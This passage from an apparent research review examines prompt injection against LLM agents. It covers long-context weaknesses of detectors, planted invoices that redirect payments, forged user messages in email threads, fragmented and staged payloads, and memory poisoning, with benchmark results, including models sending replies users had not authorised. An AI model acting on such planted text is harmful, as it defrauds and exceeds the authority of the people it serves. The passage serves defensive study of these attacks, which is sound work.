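The sandwich did slightly better with long passages on all three models, but it did worse with them under a stronger attack. Phan and colleagues built this adaptive attack against their own defence, a filter that passes on only the sentences most relevant to the question. The attack planted two disguised payloads, one at each end of the text. On Llama-3.1-70B, its success rate against the sandwich rose from 16 per cent in short passages to 40 per cent in long ones, and against the filter from 5 to 23 per cent.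 The filter's rise may be partly because it keeps up to 5 pieces of a short passage but up to 40 of a long one, which gives a disguised payload more chances to get through.

### Detectors and long inputs

Many defences rely on a detector, usually a small model that reads incoming text and flags probable injections. Detectors often can't read a long document at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares 14 detectors, ten of which are set to read at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, at a time. The software around such a detector must either skip the rest of a longer document or split the document into segments and check each one. If it skips the rest, a payload on the second page gets through unchecked.

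When Liu, Jia and colleagues ran nine detectors on their generated documents, most either missed many attacks or raised many false alarms.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT-based | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

The ranges cover the four jobs. The DeBERTa-based detector flagged nothing. It may have read only the opening of each document, although other weaknesses could produce the same result. The DistilBERT-based detector flagged everything, so its perfect record on attacks doesn't show that it can tell an attack from a harmless document. Both detectors behaved the same way on real documents.

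Splitting a document into segments helps a detector catch attacks, because the payload makes up a larger share of its segment than of the whole document. It also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and these accumulate as compromises do in the exposure formula. A 10,000-token document makes about 20 segments of 512 tokens, so if the errors are independent, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate per segment becomes about 33 per cent per document. Liu, Jia and colleagues varied the segment size and found no setting at which any of the detectors balanced missed attacks and false alarms well.

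A detector's scores may still help separate injected documents from clean ones even when its fixed threshold no longer does. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that scores many short overlapping windows and keeps the highest score. As slices of an email archive grew from 20 to 2,000 words, a fixed threshold eventually flagged every clean document, because longer documents have more windows that can score high by chance. Injected documents still scored higher than clean ones, and at each length some threshold caught at least 95 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the best threshold is known in advance, but it suggests that developers could repair some detectors by raising the threshold for longer documents.

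In an agent run, false alarms also accumulate across documents. The invoice agent reads 61 outside texts a month. If a detector wrongly flagged outside texts at a rate of 1 per cent, the owner would have about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a month. An owner who keeps getting false alarms may turn the detector off.

### Harmful requests in long contexts

Research on jailbreaking has also examined long contexts, but it measures how well models refuse harmful requests. A planted request may look harmless in itself, such as a request to pay an invoice to a given account, so context length could affect resistance to jailbreaking but not to prompt injection, or the reverse.

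Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, combined harmful requests with long, harmless text on a related subject. The share of requests that the model fulfilled rose from 23.7 to 58.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7 to 42.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. It rose only from 23 to 29 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on Mistral-7B it fell from 58 to 54.5 per cent. Mistral refused less often as the context grew, but it also became less able to carry out the requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant text had much less effect than related text, so the content of the added text mattered as well as its length.

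*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of added text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 per cent without the added text to about 40 per cent with the maximum amount. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

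The longer context also made some agents worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that can no longer complete its own task may also fail at the attacker's, so a lower attack success rate in a long context doesn't necessarily mean better resistance. Researchers can distinguish resistance from inability by checking whether the agent tried to follow the payload as well as whether it succeeded.

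### Dilution, position and distance

Three explanations come up repeatedly. Harmless text may dilute the signal a defence depends on, the payload's position in the text may matter, or the original instructions may lose influence as they get further from the point where the model acts. Liu, Jia and colleagues name dilution and position as plausible causes of their result and say their experiments can't separate the two.

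*PISanitizer* (2025) attributes the weakness of defences built for short text to dilution, since the payload is usually a small part of a long context. A simplified version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens it has read, shows how this could happen. Suppose a group of $m$ tokens, such as a warning about planted instructions, each has a relevance score $s$, and the context also contains $N$ filler tokens with a score of zero. The group then receives a share of the attention equal to

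$$w = \frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + N}$$

A 20-token warning with a score of 5 receives about 86 per cent of the attention among 500 filler tokens and about 6 per cent among 50,000. The decline may be less steep in a real model, which has many attention mechanisms working in parallel and in sequence and can learn to give relevant text higher scores.

The filler also dilutes the payload. If the warning and the payload keep their scores, extra filler reduces both shares by the same factor. Dilution alone therefore doesn't favour the attacker, which might explain why length changed so little for undefended models. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, reports a related trade-off in which payloads embedded in harmless task material were harder to notice but often weaker.

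Dilution clearly harms filters, which only have to notice a bad passage. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 filters that look for harmful content in general, not for injections. They surrounded an unsafe passage with neutral text from Wikipedia and, as a control, repeated the unsafe passage to fill the same length. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe inputs caught fell from 76 to 25 per cent with neutral filler and from 85 to 68 per cent with repetition. Dilution therefore accounts for most of the loss, though length itself also seems to do some harm.

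Chen and colleagues then measured attention to the unsafe passage in six of the filters. It fell by a factor of three to five while the inputs became 128 times longer, so the filters compensated for much of the extra text. When the researchers increased attention to the passage in the parts of the model that specialise in finding it, detection rose by up to 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. This is better evidence that reduced attention causes missed detections than a correlation between length and failure would be, but the small gain suggests that attention in those parts explains only some of the failures.

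The kind of surrounding text matters as well as the amount. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a coherent, harmless document lowered an injection detector's score for a fixed instruction, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. Length alone can't explain the difference. The detector may be judging the document's overall character. If so, an attacker would gain more by making an invoice look ordinary than by making it long.

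Evidence on position comes from moving the payload within a document of fixed length. Liu, Jia and colleagues tried this with the false-authority attack.

| Job | Payload at the front | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Only code review shows a large effect. The difference for emails could be due to chance, and CV screening was at 100 per cent throughout. When the task instruction comes before the document, moving a payload towards the end also moves it further from the instruction and closer to where the model begins its answer. The code-review result could therefore reflect either the payload's position or its distance from the instruction.

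The results for Llama-3.1-70B in the paired test by Phan and colleagues fit an explanation based on distance. In long passages, the reminder placed before the data failed, but the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's instruction after the data, did not. Both make up a tiny fraction of a long context, so dilution alone would have weakened both. However, the two defences also differ in content, since the reminder forbids something and the sandwich restates the task.

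*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar failure, again with jailbreaks. A system prompt asking the model to behave safely worked well in short contexts but did worse than no prompt in long ones. Changing the model's internal activations at every token worked at all the lengths tested. A defence applied at every token stays close to the text being generated, however long the context grows. But dilution and distance don't readily explain why an instruction would do worse than no instruction, as happened here and with the reminder on Llama-3.1-70B. An instruction that only lost its influence should leave the model at its undefended level.

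Experiments that change one factor at a time could separate these causes. Moving filler from after the instructions to before them shortens the distance without changing the total length, so if resistance recovers, distance was the problem. Hadeliya and colleagues tried this with task performance and found that padding before the task description did less damage than padding after it. Lengthening the instructions in proportion to the filler would test dilution. Moving the payload while keeping it equally far from a repeated copy of the instructions would test position.

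### A document is not a history

The injection tests that control input length all give a model one document in one pass. Their long inputs are also short for an agent. Phan and colleagues' long inputs average about 5,000 tokens, far less than the 200,000 that Hadeliya and colleagues used. In a real run, the context also includes the agent's own decisions, and compaction may remove parts of that context along the way.

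The agent's own earlier decisions could strongly affect its resistance. By the time the invoice agent opens its twentieth invoice, its context contains nineteen examples of reading an account number and paying it. These may make it more likely to pay a false account number without checking, because that continues the pattern. They may also make an unrelated demand, such as a request to forward the owner's contacts, look more out of place. That would fit Rashidi's suggestion that harmless results settle an agent into its task. A longer history could therefore weaken resistance to one payload and strengthen it against another, and tests that lengthen the context with neutral filler would reveal neither effect.

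*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) covers conversations of up to about 25 turns. As turns accumulated, models increasingly broke rules about what not to do but kept following rules about what to include in each answer. This matters for prompt injection because "do not follow instructions found in documents" is a prohibition. The paper's main explanation is that the rule receives less attention as the conversation grows. Required behaviour may also last partly because the model keeps seeing its own earlier compliance, a cause the paper's experiments can't rule out.

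Data from agents with real tasks are harder to interpret because task difficulty, the number of encounters and the length of the history all vary together. *AgentDyn* (2026) sorted the runs of an agent based on GPT-4o by the number of steps. The attack success rate was highest at around six steps and then fell. The share of legitimate tasks completed dropped from 100 per cent at two steps to 23.6 per cent beyond ten. The long runs were also the difficult ones, so attack success may have fallen later because the agent was failing at everything.

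*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a cleaner design to test conflicts between instructions of different priority, keeping the conflict the same and adding harmless turns before the model has to resolve it. A similar test for injection would have the invoice agent process zero, five, ten or nineteen clean invoices before opening the same poisoned one. Researchers would count only the runs in which the agent read the payload, and compare them with runs in which unrelated text of equal length replaced the earlier invoices. None of the studies described here does this with a real agent history, so they don't show whether an agent resists a payload less well at step 80 than at step 3.

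## How one planted passage changes the plan

A payload can do damage even if the agent's next action is harmless. Whatever the agent reads stays in its context, where it affects what the agent believes about the task, what it plans to do and which documents it opens next. One planted passage can therefore redirect a run through several steps that each look reasonable.

### From an observation to a new plan

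When an agent re-plans, it reads an observation, updates its understanding of the task, revises the remaining steps, and takes the first of them. That step returns a new observation, and the process repeats. Some agents keep the plan as a written to-do list. Others record their understanding of the task and their plan only in the notes the model writes between tool calls. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in agents, separates an agent's intent from its action and describes the intent as only a "provisional hypothetical objective". A later observation can still change that intent, for better or worse.

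Before the invoice agent opens the packaging company's attachment at step 27, it plans to look up the company, pay the bill and go on to the next invoice. The planted paragraph about a change of bank alters only the account number the agent believes is correct. The planned steps stay the same, so a log would show the same tools in the same order as for the six earlier invoices.

Now suppose the attacker also invites customers to check the new details on a certain web page. The agent now believes that there is a change to verify and a place to verify it, so at step 28 it opens that page instead of running its usual search. The attacker also wrote that page, which repeats the account number and asks customers to update their records. The agent pays at step 29 and, if it has permission to edit supplier records, adds a step to update them. Every step makes sense given what the agent believes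 at that point, but its attempt to be careful has helped the attacker by leading it to the second page.

After the attack, the agent may return to its normal work. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) compared successful attacks that the agent's final response revealed (overt) with those it did not (covert). In the covert cases, the agent went back to the user's task after carrying out the planted one, whereas in the overt cases the run ended at the attack. They then built an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task. The invoice agent's closing message, that it has paid all twenty invoices, would give the owner no hint that anything had gone wrong.

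### More of the attacker's text

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detour by a coding agent that a user has asked to investigate a software fault. Instructions on a web page tell the agent to start a local web server for its workspace files and then visit a second page. Instructions there tell it to open the server to the public internet and send the attacker the link. The agent might never have found the second page without the first.

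The exposure formula treats $q$, the chance that an observation contains a payload, as a property of the agent's surroundings. Once a payload has influenced the plan, the attacker partly controls $q$. Suppose each attacker-written page leads the agent to open one more with probability $r$. The average number of such pages it reads, counting the first, is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, one chance encounter becomes two on average, and if $r$ is 0.9, it becomes ten. These values are illustrative, and $r$ would probably fall as the detour took the agent further from its task. The detour can also displace contrary evidence, for example when the agent reads the attacker's page instead of running an independent search.

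### When the agent restates the payload

At step 27 the planted paragraph is part of a tool result. If the agent then writes in its notes that the packaging company has a new account, the claim also becomes part of $H_t$, the agent's own earlier messages. If the note omits that the only source was an attachment, the claim loses its provenance, the record of where a piece of text or a value came from.

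Ye and colleagues found that when a text's style conflicts with its role tag, the style has more influence on who the model thinks wrote it. They also found that the text's position, or a plain statement of who is speaking, can mislead the model about the source. When an agent restates a planted claim, both the style and the tag mark the claim as the model's own, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate the model.

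Some information about where text came from is lost even before the agent writes anything. *PIPES* (2026), a proposal for screening tool results, points out that a browser tool may merge an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one sequence of tokens. The agent then has to guess the source of each part from the wording.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email assistant that mistook an attacker's text for the user's. The user's request did not authorise the assistant, which was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send anything. When an email merely asserted that the assistant had permission to reply, the assistant flagged it as an injection. An attacking model then rewrote the email, putting the permission in a forged earlier message from the user, quoted further down the thread. This time the assistant reasoned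 that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission, and it sent a reply.

With up to 45 emails per scenario, the attacking model got the assistant to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for emails it had not revised. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Forging a message from the user was the most common method but not the only one, so these rates don't measure restatement alone.

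The same confusion can affect individual values in a tool call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that checks where these values came from, includes a warning to its reviewing model that agents sometimes follow an instruction in a document but attribute the resulting value to the user's prompt. An audit that relies on the agent's own account of its sources would miss this.

Planted content can spread further when agents hand work to one another. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) ran a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents with separate instructions and contexts, and planted content only in the first. Another model judged whether each agent's output reflected that content. In 100 runs without a defence, the number of contaminated outputs rose from 40 at the first agent to 47, 72 and 75 at the next three. So in at least 35 runs, the final output was contaminated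 even though the first agent's output had been judged clean. The agents may have passed the content on by restating it in their messages, but it may also have travelled through shared tool settings.

Asking the agent to check its own answer is an unreliable remedy, probably because the check happens in the same contaminated context. When Wang tried this on four models, the share of contaminated answers fell from 100 to 55 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, stayed at 75 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, and rose from 70 to 80 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4. The rise is two runs in 20 and could be chance. In a separate test, a check in a fresh context reduced contamination on all eight models, by 20 to 79 per cent.

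### Commands, false facts and priorities

An explicit command adds a step that the user's task does not need, such as forwarding the owner's contacts. A false fact, such as the new account number, makes a harmful step look like part of the task. Planted text can also shift the agent's priorities. If several documents emphasize that late payment is costly and that checks cause delays, the agent may begin to skip its supplier searches, even though no single document contains an instruction to do so.

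*PIPES* shows why the difference between a command and a false fact matters to a defender. An agent has to choose between a merchant rated 4.5 and the attacker's merchant, rated 3.9. Either an instruction or a false rating, placed in the same merchant-controlled field, makes the agent choose the attacker's merchant, but only the instruction triggers a block. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the false rating.

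There is less evidence on gradual shifts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes an agent's early interactions may distort its sense of what the user allows, but they tested only histories that no attacker had shaped. In 300 scenarios, a user authorised an agent to handle certain requests from a particular sender, who eventually asked for something outside that scope.

| Model | Improper request carried out, no history | After one to ten legitimate requests |
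|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models apparently inferred the limits from the legitimate requests. This is evidence that a longer history does not always weaken resistance, although ten requests is a short history for an agent.

### How soon the effect appears

Wang also measured how many tool calls an agent made before planted content first showed in its behaviour. GPT-4o-mini completed 270 runs with planted content, 90 for each of three kinds of task. In each group of 90, the planted content was a false fact in 30 runs, a preference in 30 and an instruction in 30.

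| Task | Runs affected | Average tool calls before the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 36.7% | 1.01 |
| Recommending code | 27.8% | 1.50 |
| Analysing security | 98.9% | 0.70 |
| All runs | 54.4% | 1.07 |

The effect typically appeared about one call into the run. This figure is rough because the overall average weights the three groups equally, even though the payload affected far more runs in one of them. It doesn't support the idea that payloads usually lie dormant for dozens of steps, but it can't rule out late effects in longer runs. Wang also planted content in system prompts, tools or response policies, which carry more authority than a web page.

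A longer test counted conversation turns instead of tool calls. The next table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the model showed the planted behaviour at the start and then 20 turns later.

| Planted content | Qwen2.5-coder 3B | Qwen2.5-coder 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Persona | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
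| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |

In three of the twelve combinations, the behaviour was absent at first but present in every run by turn 20. The paper's text gives the number as four, but its table lists three. A test of only the first answer would have recorded those attacks as failures. The samples are tiny, so five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, and the models are old.

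Preferences were the only content that lasted on all three models. Wang suggests that a model can sometimes correct a false fact from its own knowledge but has nothing to compare a preference with. It would also have nothing to compare many facts in an agent's work with, such as a packaging company's account number, which no model learns in training.

### Payloads written for the task

Weng and colleagues define a task as context-dependent if the right next action depends on what the agent reads during the run as well as on the user's request. In the notation used earlier, with the developer's instructions and the agent's history left out for simplicity, the right action is

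$$a_t = \pi(U, O_t)$$

A context-aware injection places a payload in an observation $o_j$ that matters to the task. The attacker writes the payload for that particular task and aims it at the decision that $o_j$ is supposed to inform. If $\tilde{O}_t$ is the set of observations with the payload included, the attack succeeds when

$$\tilde{a}_t = \pi(U, \tilde{O}_t) \not\equiv a_t$$

where $\equiv$ means that two actions are equivalent for the purposes of the task. The false account number qualifies because the agent opens the invoice to find out where to send the money. An order to send the attacker the computer's network address would be a generic injection, since it could go into any document.

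Weng and colleagues' benchmark, AgentLure, has 320 samples: ten tasks in each of four settings, with each task tested under eight kinds of attack. Some payloads supply a false value for a tool call, and others invent a condition, such as a compliance rule, that sends the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini on AgentLure and on three older benchmarks with generic attacks. These are the results without a defence.

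| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLure | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| AgentDojo | 38.1% | 65.0% | 42.8% |
| ASB | 40.0% | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| BIPIA | 19.8% | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Context-aware attacks did not succeed more often than generic ones overall. This fits the trade-off between stealth and strength in *AgentCanary*. However, the tasks and the attackers' goals differ between benchmarks, so the table is not a direct comparison. A direct comparison would require a generic and a context-aware payload with the same goal in the same document.

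The damage to the user's task differs much more. Task completion fell by 54 percentage points on AgentLure, compared with 22, 7 and 2 points on the others. Part of the fall comes from successful attacks, because a payment to the wrong account is also a failed task. But at least 32.8 per cent of the attacked runs on AgentLure achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's, while only 7.5 per cent of tasks failed without an attack. Many payloads apparently disrupted the plan without achieving the attacker's goal, and attack success rates don't measure this harm.

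Simple textual defences did little to stop the attacks. Attacks succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time when delimiters marked off outside text, and 33.1 per cent with a reminder not to follow instructions in that text, both slightly above the undefended rate. Repeating the user's request after each tool result lowered the rate to 18.8 per cent, but also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 92.5 to 75 per cent.

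Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, compared types of context-aware attack, also on GPT-4o-mini. They tested Progent, which enforces rules on tool use, and MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task masked and compares the tool calls from the two runs. Both defences almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to a different tool. Neither did much better than no defence when a payload changed a value, faked a condition or corrupted a calculation, so that the agent used a permitted tool for a bad reason.

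### An argument that injection will persist

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack that works through context without blocking some legitimate requests. Their premise is that a useful agent has to act on what it reads. *RAISED* (2026), a method for training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a tool result containing an instruction to confirm an action by entering a code sent to the agent's inbox. An agent that ignored every such instruction could not finish the task. Wang and colleagues report that 34 of 41 published defences cannot support context-dependent tasks because they judge actions by the user's prompt alone.

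Chang and colleagues next assume that whether an agent can legitimately act on a text depends on more than its words. In their example, a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is something to report if the user asked for a summary, but a valid command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe what legitimacy does depend on using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory judges a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. They apply the same five criteria to an agent's actions. For example, if an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, paying is appropriate if the approval is real.

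An attacker can then supply a false value for any of these criteria, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. Where the agent has no way to check, it cannot tell a real approval from an invented one. Let $w^+$ be a situation in which the action is appropriate, and $w^-$ one in which an attacker has faked the same appearance. If the agent has the same information in both after making every check available to it, it must act with the same probability $p$ in both. Its two error rates are linked:

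$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts in } w^-} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses in } w^+} = 1$$

If an invoice agent cannot tell forged notices of new bank details from real ones, either the share of forgeries it accepts or the share of real notices it rejects will be 50 per cent or more. An agent that always accepted these notices would accept every forgery, and one that never did would reject every real change of bank.

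The proof is valid, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show every deployment has one. An agent can tell the two situations apart with a signed message, a question to the user or an independent record. For the packaging company, a phone call to a number from an old contract might be enough. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect, but do not prove, that the ambiguity will become more common as agents work autonomously, because attackers can keep inventing contexts while each kind of check covers only some of them.

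The theorem also does not establish how often the bad case occurs. If one in 1,000 uncheckable notices were forged, an agent that accepted them all would be wrong about 0.1 per cent of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much money is at stake and how many more forgeries a successful one would attract.

### The email experiment

To test how detectors and models handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. One version claimed authority, for instance by citing a company policy that let the assistant send acknowledgements. The neutral version made an ordinary request, sometimes adding that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers combined each version with two levels of user permission, one allowing the assistant only to read and summarise, the other allowing it to reply.

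They first ran two of Meta's injection detectors on the emails alone, leaving out the user's request. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen authority email than to a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

The experiment's design made the detectors likely to perform poorly. The rules for generating the emails banned phrases these detectors look for, such as "ignore previous instructions", and required both versions to mention the assistant or an automated reply. The experiment therefore shows that detectors built for one kind of attack miss another. It leaves open whether a detector could learn to recognise claims of authority, though one that flagged all such claims would also flag the true ones.

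The researchers then gave two models a tool for sending email and recorded how often each model used it. SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injection.

| User's permission and type of email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Read only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only, email claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| May reply, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
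| May reply, email claiming authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

With read-only permission, the correct rate was zero. Both models failed badly, but the false claim of authority added only three or four percentage points. Most of the failure came from the models exceeding the user's request when an email invited a reply, whether or not the email made a false claim. The table is therefore weak evidence that invented authority is what misleads agents. The forged messages that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence.

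SecAlign's higher rates suggest that training against recognisable injections does not teach a model to respect the limits of a request, and might make it worse at this. Neither model sent anything when tested on 4,300 injections that people wrote for an earlier contest. When told to report suspicious content, though, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6 per cent.

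### Detectors and limits on actions

A detector that reads only the incoming text will give a true claim and a false one the same score if they use the same words, and training cannot change this. A detector that also had the user's request and the supplier's payment history could do better, because it would have information that differs between the two cases. Text-only detectors can still catch payloads that look like attacks.

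The argument does not rule out defenses that limit an agent's actions. Such a defense can make $p$ zero for a dangerous action, but the agent will then refuse some legitimate requests too. If software outside the model holds every payment to a new account until the owner confirms it, a forged notice alone cannot trigger the payment. When a supplier really has changed banks, the payment is delayed and the owner has to answer a question. If the owner can check with the supplier, that may settle whether the notice is genuine. Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text also limits what a payload can change, but makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

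Clearer permissions can also reduce the ambiguity. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested another 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34 per cent of scenarios, but in none when the user stated that external communication needed their approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65 to 12 per cent, so a written rule is weaker than a restriction the model cannot override.

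A restriction also has to cover the detail the attacker wants to change. An agent allowed to make payments to any recipient could still pay the false account. Tracing the account number to its source might not help. Weng and colleagues report that their defence, which audits the evidence behind each action, approved a payment based on a forged invoice because the attacker's account was the only one in the evidence.

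## Attacks spread over several steps

In a one-shot attack, a single observation contains the attacker's whole demand, so the model has a fair chance of noticing it. A staged attack splits the demand across several observations that each look harmless alone. Staging is hard against a chatbot that reads one document and answers once, because the chatbot takes no actions between reading one piece and the next. An agent's actions can lead it from one planted text to another, as when the agent followed the packaging company's invoice to the attacker's web page.

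Suppose a dishonest supplier wants the invoice agent to pay last month's bill twice. An open demand for a second payment would clash with the firm's records, so the supplier instead sends an account statement that lists the bill as unpaid. The agent searches the mailbox for an explanation and finds an email, also from the supplier, saying that the bank returned the payment. Paying again then looks like correcting an error. Honest suppliers send statements and notices like these, and each of the agent's actions is a sensible response to what it has just read.

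Splitting also has a cost for the attacker, because the agent must find every piece and act on it. If an attack has $k$ stages and the agent goes along with each one with probability $s$, the attack succeeds with probability $s^k$. It does better than a one-shot attack with success rate $f$ only if

$$s^k > f$$

With three stages, $s$ has to exceed 27 per cent to beat a one-shot attack that works 2 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent to beat one that works 60 per cent of the time. Staging should therefore be most useful against a model that rejects overt demands but accepts small, plausible steps. Each extra stage also adds a text that a filter could flag.

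### Five types of attack, three of them injections

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in February, was the first benchmark for attacks of this kind. It has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, including a workplace email account and an online shop. A team of language models runs each attack. A planner devises a strategy, an attacker writes the text and revises it in response to what the agent does, and a judge decides whether the attack worked.

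In two of the five attack types, the user is the attacker. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent over several messages to carry out a harmful task. This succeeded in 27.2 to 78.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In tool chaining, the user requests a series of tool calls that are each harmless alone but harmful together. This succeeded in 73.3 to 96.3 per cent of cases. These results show that agents can miss the overall purpose of a sequence of requests, but they don't measure indirect injection, because the requests come with the user's authority.

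The other three types work through planted text:

- Task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's and links the two with intermediate steps. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the planted text first gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox. What it finds there then gives it a reason to send the email.
- Objective drifting gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
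- Memory poisoning gets false user preferences into the notes that an agent keeps for later sessions.

The next table shows the share of cases where the attacker fully achieved the goal within the permitted number of turns. The one-shot column gives results for a standard message that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first, and it should be compared with task injection.

| Model | One-shot message | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
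|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

Resistance to one type of attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. GPT-5.1 resisted task injection better than Gemini 3 Flash but was far more vulnerable to objective drifting.

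The paper also gives each model an overall score, which is the mean of its results for all five attack types. It lists 69.9 per cent for GPT-5.1, but the mean of that model's five results is 60.2. The overall scores for the other five models are correct. The overall scores are a poor guide to injection because they include the two user-driven types. Over the three injection types alone, the mean is 48.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 14.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose listed overall score is 28.9.

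### Splitting or adapting?

The rates in the one-shot and task-injection columns all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 144. If each rate is based on 144 cases, staging raised successes from 90 to 115 on GPT-4o, from 3 to 31 on GPT-5.1, and from 59 to 62 on Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini increase could easily be chance. The comparison may cover only banking, because *ROPE* (2026), which tested a defence on the benchmark's released cases, counts 144 banking cases among them.

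The two attacks also differ in more than the number of stages. The one-shot message was a fixed template. For the staged attack, GPT-5.1 wrote text for each task, saw the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and could rewrite the text in up to five rounds. The gain could come from splitting the demand, tailoring it to the task or retrying. To separate these, Jiang and colleagues would have needed a one-shot attack with the same tailoring and number of retries.

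Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Divide and Inject*. Their attack splits an instruction into two incomplete fragments and adds a cue for the agent to combine them. They tried it on seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, testing each model on 81 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An automatic search revised the attack based on the agent's behavior, using up to 129 runs per pair.

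| Attack | Goals achieved, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| Fragments in long filler text, no search | 5.1% |
| Whole instruction, with search | 32.8% |
| Fragments in long filler text, with search | 61.4% |

Fragments outperformed a whole instruction only after the search had adapted them. On GPT-5.1, a whole instruction revised by the search achieved the goal for 46.9 per cent of pairs. This was higher than the rate for AgentLAB's staged attack on the same model, and over twenty times the rate for AgentLAB's fixed one-shot message. Much of the gain in AgentLAB may well have come from adapting the text, although the tasks differ and 129 runs is a generous allowance for the search.

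On the four models where fragmentation had helped most, fragments with a cue never succeeded without filler, but succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time with 8,000 tokens of it. This complete failure without filler is hard to explain, since two fragments side by side amount to nearly the whole instruction, which succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time without filler. Adding filler to the whole instruction lowered its success rate slightly, to 25.3 per cent.

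In these tests, both fragments were in the same retrieved text, so the attack wasn't spread over several steps. When Lee and colleagues placed the fragments in separate tool results, the average rate was 40.7 per cent with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6 per cent with 16,000. With 16,000 tokens, the rate was 96.3 per cent on Ministral-3-14B, 3.7 per cent on Qwen-3.6-27B and zero on GPT-5.6-Luna. This version also repeated each fragment three times and added an opening note encouraging the agent to remember related information, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

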